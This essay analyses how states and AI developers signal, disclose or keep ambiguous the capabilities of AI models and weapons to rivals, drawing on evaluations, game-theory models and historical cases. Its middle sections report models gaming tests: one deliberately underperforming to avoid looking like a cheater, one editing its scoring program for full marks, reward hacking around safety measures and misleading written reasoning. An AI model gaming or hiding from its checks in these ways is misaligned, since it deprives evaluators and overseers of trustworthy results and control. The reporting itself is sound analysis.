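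Ten attempts give only a rough estimate. Three successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 11 to 60 percent, and six successes are compatible with a rate from about 31 to 83 percent. If both versions had a true success rate of 45 percent, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 26 percent of the time. The average number of steps is more informative than the number of complete attacks because it also reflects progress made in failed attempts.

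The networks were also easy targets. AISI gave the model network access at the start, nobody defended the networks, and AISI did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. Goldstein's article made a much stronger claim, calling the model potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history. A holder may benefit for a while if rivals believe such a claim, but their technical staff will read AISI's caveats.

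Because AISI disclosed the number of attempts and the computing budget, outsiders can estimate the price of an attack. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, which at Anthropic's list prices cost at most $2,500 if they are all input and $12,500 if they are all output. At a success rate of 3 in 10, one complete takeover would cost between $8,300 and $42,000, or less if the attempts stop early. A rival can infer that money would hardly limit how many poorly defended networks the holder could attack.

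### What makes an assessment credible

A developer without a strong model can still claim a high score. An outside evaluator makes this harder, provided it can publish bad results and does not profit from good ones. AISI doesn't sell models, and it reported the failure on Cooling Tower along with the successes. But it depends on developers for access to unreleased models, which gives it some reason not to offend them.

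Independence also depends on what the evaluator may publish. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent part of 2026 investigating how much Anthropic's own AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any confidential information in the report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers.

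METR could still publish its main conclusion. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes it as finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't check how METR reached that figure and have to rely on its reputation, but they at least know how much is missing.

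A test is harder to tailor to a claim if the test existed first. AISI had years of results by the time it tested Mythos Preview. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. If AISI had created its tests in April, nobody could have known whether this result was unusual.

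Outsiders can also judge a model by comparing it with ones they know. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks from different organizations into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent range of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. Someone who has used GPT-5.5 can get a rough idea of Mythos Preview from that gap without using it.

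In the same comparison, Epoch AI found good support for Anthropic's claim of a large improvement in exploiting known flaws, but less for its claim of an improvement in finding new ones. In May 2026, reports of serious flaws at 21 organizations were 262 percent above their 2025 level, but the organizations were also spending far more on looking for them. In curl, a program whose code many experts and AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than earlier tools had.

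An assessment is more believable if a false one would hurt whoever published it. Once a company releases a model, every customer can check the scores it published earlier, so Anthropic's release of Fable 5 probably made its next assessment easier to believe. Statements to investors also carry a legal risk. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that when Anthropic filed to sell its shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating its research. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its investigation, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

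A securities filing is imperfect evidence. Investors can sue a company over a false statement, but they are more likely to sue it for failing to mention a danger than for warning of one that never came. A company therefore risks fairly little by warning that something "may" happen.

### Evaluators allied with the holder

AISI is part of the government of Britain, a close American ally, and Anthropic is an American company. A Chinese official could reasonably wonder whether Britain would publish an honest result if a false one would help to deter China. Anthropic also blocks access to Mythos Preview from China, according to The Decoder, so Chinese experts could not simply repeat the tests.

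Distrust of the evaluator makes an assessment less informative, but not necessarily worthless. In the earlier example, a rival initially believed there was a 0.3 probability that the holder was able. The holder then passed a test that 90 percent of able holders and 20 percent of unable ones would pass. Now suppose the rival thinks the evaluator may be a partisan who would announce a pass regardless of the result.

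| Chance that the evaluator is a partisan | Rival's belief after a pass | The rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.66 | Hold back |
| 25% | 0.50 | Hold back |
| 46% | 0.42 | Indifferent |
| 75% | 0.34 | Attack |

In this example, a pass deters the rival until it thinks there is a nearly 50 percent chance that the evaluator is lying. A harder test would not help much once the rival is that suspicious. Even if no holder without the capability could pass an honest evaluation, a rival that saw a 75 percent chance that the evaluator was partisan would, after a pass, see only about a 36 percent chance that the holder had the capability.

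There are some reasons to put the chance well below half. AISI addressed its results mainly to British organizations and told them to improve their security. Inventing a threat would have made those organizations spend money needlessly and damaged AISI's standing in Britain. AISI also published a description of its simulated networks, so a rival can build similar ones and test the models it has. If the rival's ranking of those models matches AISI's, the rival has more reason to believe AISI's results for the model it can't test.

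A rival may also suspect an allied evaluator of understating a model's capability, since a government that hopes to use the model for espionage might prefer to publish a modest score. AISI described its findings as a minimum, so a cautious rival would assume that the model could do more, whether it trusted AISI or not.

### Why scores can be too low or too high

Most tests give a model less time and computing power than a determined user would. Mythos Preview's results on the simulated networks were still improving when it reached AISI's limit of 100 million tokens. In its separate estimates of task length, AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the newest models succeeded so often that AISI could not calculate a task length.

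An outside group tested Mythos Preview's research skills by asking it to rediscover five insights from unpublished work on machine learning. Mythos Preview found four and Opus 4.6 found two. The group attributed Mythos Preview's failure to find the fifth partly to its poor judgment about its own ideas and partly to a lack of time.

A score can also describe the wrong version of a model. Epoch AI found that some of the first comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview. People who called the two models about equal were right about that version, but the partners in Project Glasswing had a much stronger one.

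Developers can make a model look better than it is by choosing what to report. For each of its tests of biological knowledge, Anthropic published the highest score that any version of Mythos Preview had reached. This is sensible for judging danger because it makes an underestimate less likely. But it resembles hiding some of the attempts in a demonstration, since there may be no single version that earned all the published scores.

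Even an accurate score may reflect a narrow skill. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 250 chances to turn known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, and the test left out some of the browser's defenses. When Anthropic removed the two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Without that second test, readers could not have known whether the model had a general skill or had succeeded only because those two flaws were easy to exploit.

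Published assessments leave out some of the most important evidence. Anthropic's index of capabilities rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast before Mythos Preview as it had earlier, depending on where the company divided the period. Anthropic attributed the rise to human research, not to help from AI, but acknowledged that its most direct evidence for this was the hardest to substantiate because the details were sensitive. A rival that wants to know whether the holder's AI is speeding up AI development therefore learns only that the holder thinks it isn't.

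Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test. Anthropic's researchers examined the internal activity of Mythos Preview during simulated conversations that tested its conduct. They found signs that the model recognized a test in 7.6 percent of its turns, and in most of those turns it did not mention this. In ordinary coding work the figure was about 0.3 percent. Because the conversations tested conduct, these numbers don't show that the model held back on tests of ability.

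Anthropic separately checked whether Mythos Preview deliberately underperformed on capability tests. Another model read 1,000 test transcripts and flagged 20 as suspicious, which a researcher then checked. One contained something like deliberate underperformance. Mythos Preview had found the answers to a prediction task on the computer where it was working. It used them but submitted an imperfect result because a perfect one might look like cheating. In two other transcripts, it changed the scoring program to give itself full marks.

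A model can score too high by tampering with its own test, or too low by avoiding suspicion. The net effect depends on how carefully the evaluator reads the transcripts. A second model found each problem in at most a handful of the 1,000 transcripts, though it may have missed some cases.

### Time horizons and autonomy

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, reflects autonomy more closely than a percentage score on a test does. METR gives skilled people and models the same tasks, and measures a task's length by how long the people need. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate without help drops to 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people two hours.

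In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Publicly available models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks.

For a rival, this means that a model can complete a long, clearly defined piece of work on its own. But a 50 percent success rate is low for an operation that the holder can't repeat. A plan that depends on four such tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success, works about 6 percent of the time. For its hacking tasks, AISI also calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time, which is always shorter. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was only 16 minutes under the token limit.

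The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that required more judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not find any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. A holder could point to the 27-hour figure as evidence that its agents can break into a network without supervision, but not that they would choose targets sensibly.

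METR's update covers only public models, so a rival has to extrapolate to estimate the time horizon of a holder's unreleased model. At the doubling rate, a model thought to be three months ahead would have a horizon of about 48 hours, and one six months ahead would have a horizon of 86 hours. These estimates assume that the trend continues, but a single model can depart from it, as Mythos Preview did.

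The measure is also running short of tasks long enough to test new models. The longest task in AISI's set would take an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could conclude that the model's horizon was long but not how long. Evaluators need people to attempt the tasks for comparison, and few organizations can pay experts to spend weeks on each one. As models improve, rivals may increasingly learn from an honest assessment only that a model is better than the test can measure.

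### What developers propose to disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic have begun to publish a measure that does not depend on a supply of hard tasks. In the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a text. Its pretraining loss is

loss = average of −ln(*p*),

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A better model gives higher probabilities and has a lower loss.

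OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses in November 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes the data, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested all the models on the same text from its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. With the loss measured in natural logarithms, this means the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose by about 2 percent a year at first and then about 17 percent a year.

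Kaplan replied in December with the losses of Anthropic's models, going back to the first Claude model of 2023, according to 机器之心. Both companies included models they had not released. They said they wanted to slow the race, not to intimidate anyone. Pachocki had proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed shared measures but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

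Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of capabilities and o3 scored 149, a difference due mostly to reinforcement learning. Models learn much of what they need to act as agents in that stage, so a rival that watched only loss could miss a large gain in autonomy.

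Developers can also manipulate the figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its loss would make it look weaker than it was. A company that wanted to frighten its rivals would make its model look stronger than it was by training it on text very similar to the test. Outsiders could not easily detect this, because they don't have OpenAI's private code and can't repeat the measurement.

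Outside evaluators could solve part of this problem by keeping a secret collection of text and measuring every developer's models on it. The evaluators whom Anthropic plans to admit could begin with its models. If they also tested the finished models on long tasks, a rival could compare the measured effect of reinforcement learning across companies.

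## Deliberate ambiguity

Deliberate ambiguity is a policy of neither confirming nor denying a capability. It suits a holder whose rival already takes the possibility seriously. In the earlier example, the rival held back once it put the chance that the holder had the capability at about 0.42. If the rival already puts the chance at 0.5, the holder gains nothing by passing a public test, while failing one would cut the rival's estimate to about 0.11 and invite an attack.

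Ambiguity differs from secrecy, in which the rival suspects nothing. Soviet leaders in the 1960s did not know how well the United States could track their submarines, so this ability could not deter them. Ambiguity also differs from bluffing, in which the holder claims something false, as in the U.S. Army's plan to fake a missile interception. A holder that stays ambiguous has told no lie, so a rival that learns the truth has less reason to distrust the holder's other statements.

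Secrecy and ambiguity differ in what the rival believes, so a leak can turn secrecy into ambiguity without the holder choosing it. Fuhrmann's deterrence by doubt depends on ambiguity and, unlike his other two strategies, involves no delay.

### A model of ambiguity

It is easy to see why a weak state might want rivals to overestimate it. It is less obvious why a state that has a weapon would hide it, or why a stronger rival might be better off not knowing. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, explain both with a model of a big power, A, and a small power, B. Everyone knows that A has advanced weapons. B starts without them but can try to get them. The game has five steps:

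1. A privately learns how much it would gain from attacking B, and B privately learns whether it is "normal" or "crazy".
2. A may send B a message, which costs nothing and need not be true.
3. B decides whether to invest in weapons. The investment may fail, and only B finds out.
4. B decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and who publish whether B is armed.
5. A decides whether to attack.

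A "crazy" B is rational but has different aims. It might share its weapons with terrorists, for example, so its weapons are more dangerous to A. Inspectors can find weapons but can't tell which type of B owns them.

Let *a* be A's gain from attacking, *c* the extra cost of attacking an armed B, and *d* the harm to A from leaving an armed B alone, which is larger if B is crazy. An attack costs B a loss *L*, which weapons reduce by *s*. The payoffs for A and a normal B, before B's spending on weapons and inspections, are:

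| | B is armed | B is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| A attacks | A gets *a* − *c*, B gets −*L* + *s* | A gets *a*, B gets −*L* |
| A holds back | A gets −*d*, B gets 0 | Both get 0 |

A is a dove if *a* is negative, so it would not attack even an unarmed B. It is a hawk if it would attack a B it knew to be armed. It is an opportunist if it would attack only when it thinks B is probably weak.

The following numbers are illustrative but satisfy the assumptions of the model:

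- A's gain from attacking is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 10.
- Attacking an armed B costs A an extra 15. Leaving it alone costs A 5 if B is normal and 25 if B is crazy, and there is a 10 percent chance that B is crazy.
- An attack costs B 90 if it is unarmed and 10 if it is armed.
- A weapons program costs B 17 and succeeds half the time. An inspection costs B 1.

Suppose B always reveals its weapons when it has them. A attacks an unarmed B whenever the gain is positive, which is half the time. If B is armed, A loses 7 on average by leaving it alone and 15, minus its gain, by attacking, so A attacks only if its gain exceeds 8, which is 10 percent of the time. A successful program therefore cuts B's expected loss from 45 to 2, including the inspection. Since the program succeeds half the time, it saves B 21.5 on average, more than the 17 it costs, so B always tries to arm.

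Now suppose B never admits inspectors. In equilibrium, a crazy B always tries to arm and a normal B does so with a probability of 4/9, so B is armed a quarter of the time. The smallest gain for which A attacks is then

chance that B is armed × 15 − expected harm from leaving B alone = 3.75 − 2.25 = 1.5.

A attacks 42.5 percent of the time. For B, the program is worth 0.5 × 0.425 × 80 = 17, which is exactly what it costs, so a normal B doesn't mind whether it tries or not. Governments don't make such decisions at random, but Baliga and Sjöström point out that A would be just as uncertain if it didn't know what the program costs B.

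| | Weapons revealed | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that B is armed | 50% | 25% |
| Chance that A attacks | 30% | 42.5% |
| Payoff of a normal B | −40.5 | −38.25 |
| Payoff of a dove | −3.5 | −2.25 |
| Payoff of an opportunist with *a* = 5 | −1 | 1.25 |
| Payoff of a hawk with *a* = 9 | 1.5 | 5.25 |

Ambiguity leaves a normal B and every type of A better off. A can't credibly promise to spare a B that inspectors have found to be unarmed, so a B that expects inspections arms itself. Without inspections, A can't see B's weakness or take advantage of it, so B has less need of weapons.

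An unarmed B prefers ambiguity because revealing its weakness would raise the chance of an attack from 42.5 to 50 percent. An armed B also does better to stay silent if A expects silence, even though knowing that B is armed would by itself deter every type of A except hawks. Weapons are worth more to a crazy B in peacetime, so it gains more by avoiding an attack and has a stronger motive to reveal them. A would therefore reasonably conclude that a B that revealed its weapons was crazy, and in the example every type of A would then attack.

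The same armed B would willingly reveal its weapons if every armed state did so, because revealing them would not mark it out as crazy. Baliga and Sjöström prove that full disclosure and full ambiguity are both always possible equilibria. The rivals' expectations of each other determine which one occurs.

Ambiguity also leads to mistakes. About 8 percent of the time in the example, an opportunist attacks an armed B that it would have left alone if it had known about the weapons, and the total number of attacks rises. Someone who cares mainly about preventing war might therefore prefer inspections, even though both governments prefer to do without them.

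The result holds only for a narrow range of costs. In the example, every type of A is guaranteed to gain from ambiguity only if a program costs between 16 and 17.5. If it costs less than 12, B always tries to arm itself whether or not inspectors are coming, and ambiguity only makes opportunists attack the wrong targets. If weapons are so expensive that B wouldn't try to get them even if it could hide nothing, A has no reason to tolerate ambiguity.

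Between 12 and 16, some opportunists would rather have inspections, and A's message starts to matter. Opportunists send a tough message that amounts to a demand for inspections, and B responds by arming and revealing any weapons it gets. Doves send a conciliatory message because they want B to stay unarmed. Hawks send the same conciliatory message because they intend to attack and want B to be weak when they do. B can trust the conciliatory message only if hawks are rare enough compared with doves.

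A published capability assessment is the AI equivalent of an inspection. A state that expects an assessment to expose its weakness has a reason to build a capability first, so compulsory testing could encourage development in some countries. But in the model, A can only attack or not attack, while a rival that suspects an AI capability can also build its own. B is also either armed or unarmed in the model, though Baliga and Sjöström acknowledge that real programs take several steps and that a state partway through may be vulnerable to a preemptive attack. An AI developer with a trained system but no tested way to deploy it is in a similar position.

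### Silence as evidence of weakness

The economics of selling suggests that ambiguity shouldn't work. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller whose boxes each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller can't lie about the number but may leave a box unlabeled. The seller will label a box of 100. Buyers then know that an unlabeled box holds at most 99, so the seller will label a box of 99 too, and so on down. In the end, buyers assume that an unlabeled box is empty.

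Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who can withhold facts but not misstate them. Buyers treat anything he leaves out with "extreme skepticism", so his best response is to disclose everything. If rivals reasoned this way about AI, every holder except the weakest would publish its test results, and rivals would take silence as an admission of having nothing.

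The argument assumes that disclosure is free. Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that a manager who has to pay to disclose will reveal only sufficiently good news. His later survey, *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), calls the loss of proprietary information arguably the most compelling such cost. Investors still expect withheld news to be worse than average, but they can't tell how much worse.

Suppose holders have capabilities that range evenly from 0 to 100, each wants rivals to think highly of it, and disclosure costs a fixed amount on the same scale. A holder discloses if its capability minus the cost exceeds what rivals infer from silence:

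| Cost of disclosure | Holders that stay silent | What rivals infer from silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 |
| 10 | Those below 20 | 10 |
| 30 | Those below 60 | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

At a disclosure cost of 30, a holder with a capability of 55 stays silent, even though its rivals then estimate its capability at 30. Richarson (2001), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, summarizes another of Verrecchia's results, that when the cost is fixed, managers with more precise information disclose more of it because investors penalize them more for withholding it. Silence should therefore hurt a developer with exact test scores more than one with only a vague impression of its model.

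If disclosure has a fixed cost below 50, the strongest holders still disclose. But the cost may well rise with capability, since a stronger model gives rivals more to copy and regulators more to worry about. *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined* (Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor, 2020) studies companies whose disclosure costs rise with the amount of private information they have. In the example, everyone discloses if disclosure costs 40 percent of a holder's capability, but nobody does at 60 percent, so observers can't tell the strongest holder from the weakest.

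According to Verrecchia's survey, withholding can also last because outsiders may doubt whether a silent manager knows anything. A developer that has not finished testing its model has no score to publish, so its silence may reflect a lack of results rather than a weak model.

Ambiguity survives in Baliga and Sjöström's model even though inspections cost very little, because a rival that learns of a stronger weapon may be deterred or may decide to attack. By contrast, buyers' skepticism forces a seller of apples to disclose how many there are only because both sides agree that more is better.

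### Iraq, Israel and North Korea

Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in the early 1990s but not in the late 1990s, and Saddam Hussein appears to have chosen ambiguity in both periods. This fits the model, in which armed and unarmed states behave alike.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations Security Council required Iraq to declare and destroy its weapons. If Iraq was armed, a full declaration would have confirmed its enemies' fears, so Iraq would have had a motive to be vague. But vagueness helped keep international sanctions in place for more than a decade, a drawback that the model leaves out. The war itself provides little evidence about deterrence by doubt, because the American-led coalition already knew that Iraq had chemical weapons and was responding to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

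The evidence about motive is better for the years before the 2003 invasion. Baliga and Sjöström cite an account in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons. He "flatly rejected" a suggestion that the government remove all doubt about it, because he thought this would embolden his enemies to attack. This strategy of deterrence by doubt did not prevent the US invasion.

One attack doesn't refute the theory, since even in the example A attacks an ambiguous B 42.5 percent of the time. But Saddam may have misjudged which type of opponent he faced. Baliga and Sjöström describe a "tough dove", who would leave an unarmed B alone but would attack an armed one for fear that it was crazy. American leaders justified the invasion partly by the danger that Iraq would give weapons to terrorists, which is how a tough dove would reason. An unarmed B facing such an opponent would do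 better to prove that it has no weapons, because leaving A in doubt makes an attack more likely.

By then Iraq could not easily prove that it had disarmed. It had obstructed inspections for years, so even an honest denial was hard to believe. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no stockpiles, but the U.S. government did not accept this as proof. In the model, by contrast, inspectors are infallible and everyone believes them. Like Iraq, a holder that chooses ambiguity may be unable to end it when it wants to.

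Iraq also had more than one enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that might attack if it is weak and another that might attack if it is becoming strong. Iran, which fought Iraq from 1980 to 1988, plausibly fits the first description and the United States the second. In the model, whether ambiguity is worthwhile depends on how aggressive the two adversaries are and how good their intelligence is. Iran did not attack between 1988 and 2003, but there is no way to know whether doubt about Iraq's weapons was the reason.

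Israel neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, although it is widely believed to have them. This is a puzzle for the model, because an armed B benefits from ambiguity only if A thinks it may be unarmed, and few of Israel's rivals think so. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), an account of a seminar at Columbia University, raises another difficulty. An armed state should hide its weapons from opponents that would attack only if they thought it necessary, and the writer couldn't see who such opponents would be in Israel's case.

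Baliga and Sjöström quote a more convincing explanation from a newspaper, which is that Israel's policy deters without an explicit position that "could invite sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East". Nasser had threatened to match an Israeli bomb, and Egypt probably found it easier not to follow through because Israel never announced one. Israel seems to benefit less from its rivals' uncertainty than from not making an official statement that they would have to answer. A government could benefit in the same way from not announcing an autonomous weapon that everyone suspects it has.

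North Korea is a better example of an armed state that feared an attack. Its vice minister of foreign affairs once told visiting American scientists that if they reported that the country already had nuclear weapons, "this may cause the U.S. to act against us". An armed B in the model keeps quiet for a similar reason. North Korea gave up its policy of ambiguity, however, and tested a bomb in 2006.

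### What the United States says about autonomous weapons

The Congressional Research Service, which advises the U.S. Congress, has become less definite about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. Its 2023 *Defense Primer* stated flatly that the country did not have them. The February 2024 edition was more cautious, and the January 2025 edition kept the same wording. The March 2026 edition reported only that officials had not settled the question in public.

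| Edition | Does the United States have them? | Question for Congress about U.S. development |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | It "does not currently have" them | Whether to "initiate or accelerate" it |
| February 2024 and January 2025 | It "is not known to currently have" them | Whether to "initiate or accelerate" it |
| March 2026 | Officials "have not publicly confirmed" whether it is developing or has developed them | Whether to "slow or accelerate" it |

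The changed wording of the 2026 question in the last column suggests that some development is under way, since Congress can only slow a program that exists. However, the same edition still describes these weapons as "not yet in widespread development". In all four editions, officials or military leaders warn that the United States may be compelled to develop such weapons if its competitors do.

The wording is the research service's own, so the change does not show that American policy changed. The same analyst, Kelley Sayler, wrote all four editions, and all four describe the same Pentagon directive, which was last updated in January 2023 and does not prohibit such weapons. Sayler may have become more careful. An analyst outside the Pentagon can't know that a secret weapon doesn't exist, so "is not known to" is more accurate than "does not" even if nothing has changed.

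The definition also leaves room for honest disagreement. A government that owned the drone with the switchable approval step but always left it on might sincerely tell the public that it had no autonomous weapons in use.

Congress may know more than the public. A law for the 2025 fiscal year requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. A later law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress when it waives its review. A government can therefore keep its rivals uncertain while remaining subject to oversight at home, although each additional person who knows makes a leak more likely.

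If a foreign government treated the primers as official statements, it would find the 2026 version less reassuring than the first. In 2023, it could have read both an assurance that the United States had no such weapons and a threat that it might build them if others did. The ambiguity of the 2026 version may preserve the threat, but it weakens the assurance, because the government could no longer rule out that the United States was already building the weapons. If the United States was, the government would gain nothing by holding back.

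### Unreleased AI models

Anthropic and OpenAI have published proofs by unreleased models and some of their test results, so neither company has a policy of silence. But there is still ambiguity, which nobody seems to have planned, because rivals don't know how well the strongest models act on their own, whether the companies can control them, or whether they will ever release them.

Much of what outsiders know about the gap comes from employees. In *AI employees sound alarm*, an Axios report of November 24, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the companies said that both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones on sale, and that these were difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests (Mills, 2026). Some of the work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models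 were behind security incidents such as the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Such testimony is probably more believable than a press release. A warning that the company can't control its best product hurts sales, so it isn't ordinary boasting. A company would also struggle to coordinate two dozen separate sources. But people who want to slow AI development have a reason to describe the models as frighteningly strong, and rivals can't check an anonymous description the way they could a test score.

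Even if rivals believe the whole report, its effect on deterrence is mixed. It should make them more confident that the components of a strong autonomous system exist, but less confident that the holder could use the system, since a model that doesn't follow its operators' instructions is a poor weapon. However, a promise of restraint means little if the holder can't control the model, because the model might cause harm without orders.

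The employees cite two technical problems in arguing against release. First, in reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at earning rewards by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety measures. Second, developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch dangerous plans, but the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning, and what they write is sometimes misleading. Mills reports a debate about whether to keep future models inside the companies, and some of the people she spoke to want the companies to stop training new ones.

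If the companies did keep their best models to themselves, the ambiguity would become permanent. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed a waiting period, at first of 60 to 90 days, before a developer may use a new model to help build a more capable one. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that the law should require developers to make the model public for at least 90 days before using it this way. Under his proposal, developers could still take time to add safeguards before release, and the public version could refuse to do AI research.

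Patel expects the gap to widen without such a rule. Releasing a model takes a lot of work that doesn't help a company's own research, such as building safeguards, securing cloud partners' systems and training the model to make presentations. A release may also anger the public if each new model threatens more jobs. And as progress speeds up, the same delay hides a larger difference in ability. At the doubling time of 3.6 months that METR measured, a model three months ahead can complete tasks about 1.8 times as long. If the doubling time halved, it could complete tasks about 3.2 times as long.

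Patel argues that if the models are too dangerous to release, they are also too dangerous to use for building their successors. A model that its developer can't monitor could sabotage the training of the next one, which worries him more than anything a customer might do with it. He claims that the problems a developer has to solve before releasing a model are a subset of those it has to solve before letting the model do AI research.

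That claim is too strong. A model that obeys whoever is using it could be safe among trusted researchers and dangerous in the hands of someone who wants a biological weapon. Developers who don't release such a model don't need defenses against malicious customers. But the people Mills interviewed mainly described models that escape control, and keeping those away from the public doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic's spokesperson conceded to Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

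Patel's rule would remove much of the ambiguity, because rivals could test any model that was helping to build the next one. They would still have to guess about the newest model, which its developer could train and keep private as long as it didn't use the model for AI research. A government would have to check what companies run on their own computers, or a developer could break the rule in secret. A developer that wanted to deter rivals with a strong undeployed model would have to choose between keeping it undeployed and using it for AI research to stay ahead.

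## Whether a signal prompts rivals to imitate

A rival that learns of a capability may decide to build one too. Emilio Iasiello, a cyber intelligence analyst, puts this worry strongly in OODA Loop's *China’s Mythos Moment*, writing that once one nation demonstrates a new capability, its competitors "inevitably seek to follow suit". If Iasiello is right, a holder that signals a latent capability will soon face the same capability on the other side. But a signal causes imitation only if four things are true:

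1. It tells rivals something they did not know.
2. The news makes a program of their own look more promising or more urgent.
3. Rivals can act on the news soon enough to matter.
4. They would not have done the same thing anyway.

It is hard to establish that a signal prompted a rival to imitate, because a rival that unveils something similar afterward may already have been working on it for months.

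### What an existence proof is worth

Suppose a rival is considering a program that costs 40 and would be worth 100 if it succeeded. The rival thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the capability is feasible, so the program's expected net value is 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, and the rival doesn't start it. Then someone who already has the capability demonstrates it without revealing how it works. If the rival now puts the chance at 0.9, the program's expected net value rises to 50.

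Such a demonstration is an existence proof. How much it changes depends on what the rival believed before:

| Chance of feasibility before the signal | Value of the program before | Value after the chance rises to 0.9 | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −10 | 50 | The rival starts a program |
| 0.6 | 20 | 50 | The rival already has a program and may expand it |
| 0.85 | 45 | 50 | Almost none |

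A weaker signal can be enough to prompt a rival to imitate. The program breaks even at a 0.4 chance of feasibility. The test in the earlier examples raised a rival's estimate of that chance from 0.3 to 0.66, which would make the program worth 26.

A signal that deters a rival can also encourage it to build the capability, because a rival that thinks the holder probably has the capability must think it at least as likely that the capability is feasible. In the earlier example, the threat deterred the rival once it saw a 0.42 chance that the holder had the capability, so any signal strong enough to deter it would also make a program costing 40 worthwhile. The holder is safer if the capability is expensive to build. At a cost of 60, the rival would need a 0.6 chance of feasibility, so a 0.5 belief that the holder has the capability could deter it without tempting it to build.

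News can also make a program more urgent without making it look more feasible. Suppose the rival's estimate of the chance of feasibility stays at 0.35, which makes the program worth −5. If the news makes the rival realize that being the only side without the capability would leave it 30 worse off, success is worth 130 instead of 100, and the program is worth 5.5.

### The Soviet bomb

The atomic bomb is the classic example of an existence proof, but the Soviet government already had much of the information about how to build one before the United States bombed Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. Soviet spies had reported on British and American work since 1941, and Stalin had approved a small program under the physicist Igor Kurchatov by early 1943. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

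The destruction of Hiroshima could not be faked, so it confirmed the Soviet intelligence reports about the American bomb. Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, had suspected that the reports were disinformation meant to lure the Soviet Union into enormous spending, according to an intelligence officer who handled them. David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet leaders did not grasp the bomb's political importance until Hiroshima. On August 20, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put Beria in charge of a special committee with sweeping powers to obtain labor and materials. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the American design, in August 1949.

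Hiroshima therefore changed the size and priority of a program that already existed. Even this may overstate its effect, since the spies would presumably have reported the successful American test of July 16 anyway. Hiroshima was also an attack, and demonstrating a capability without using it is unlikely to create as much urgency.

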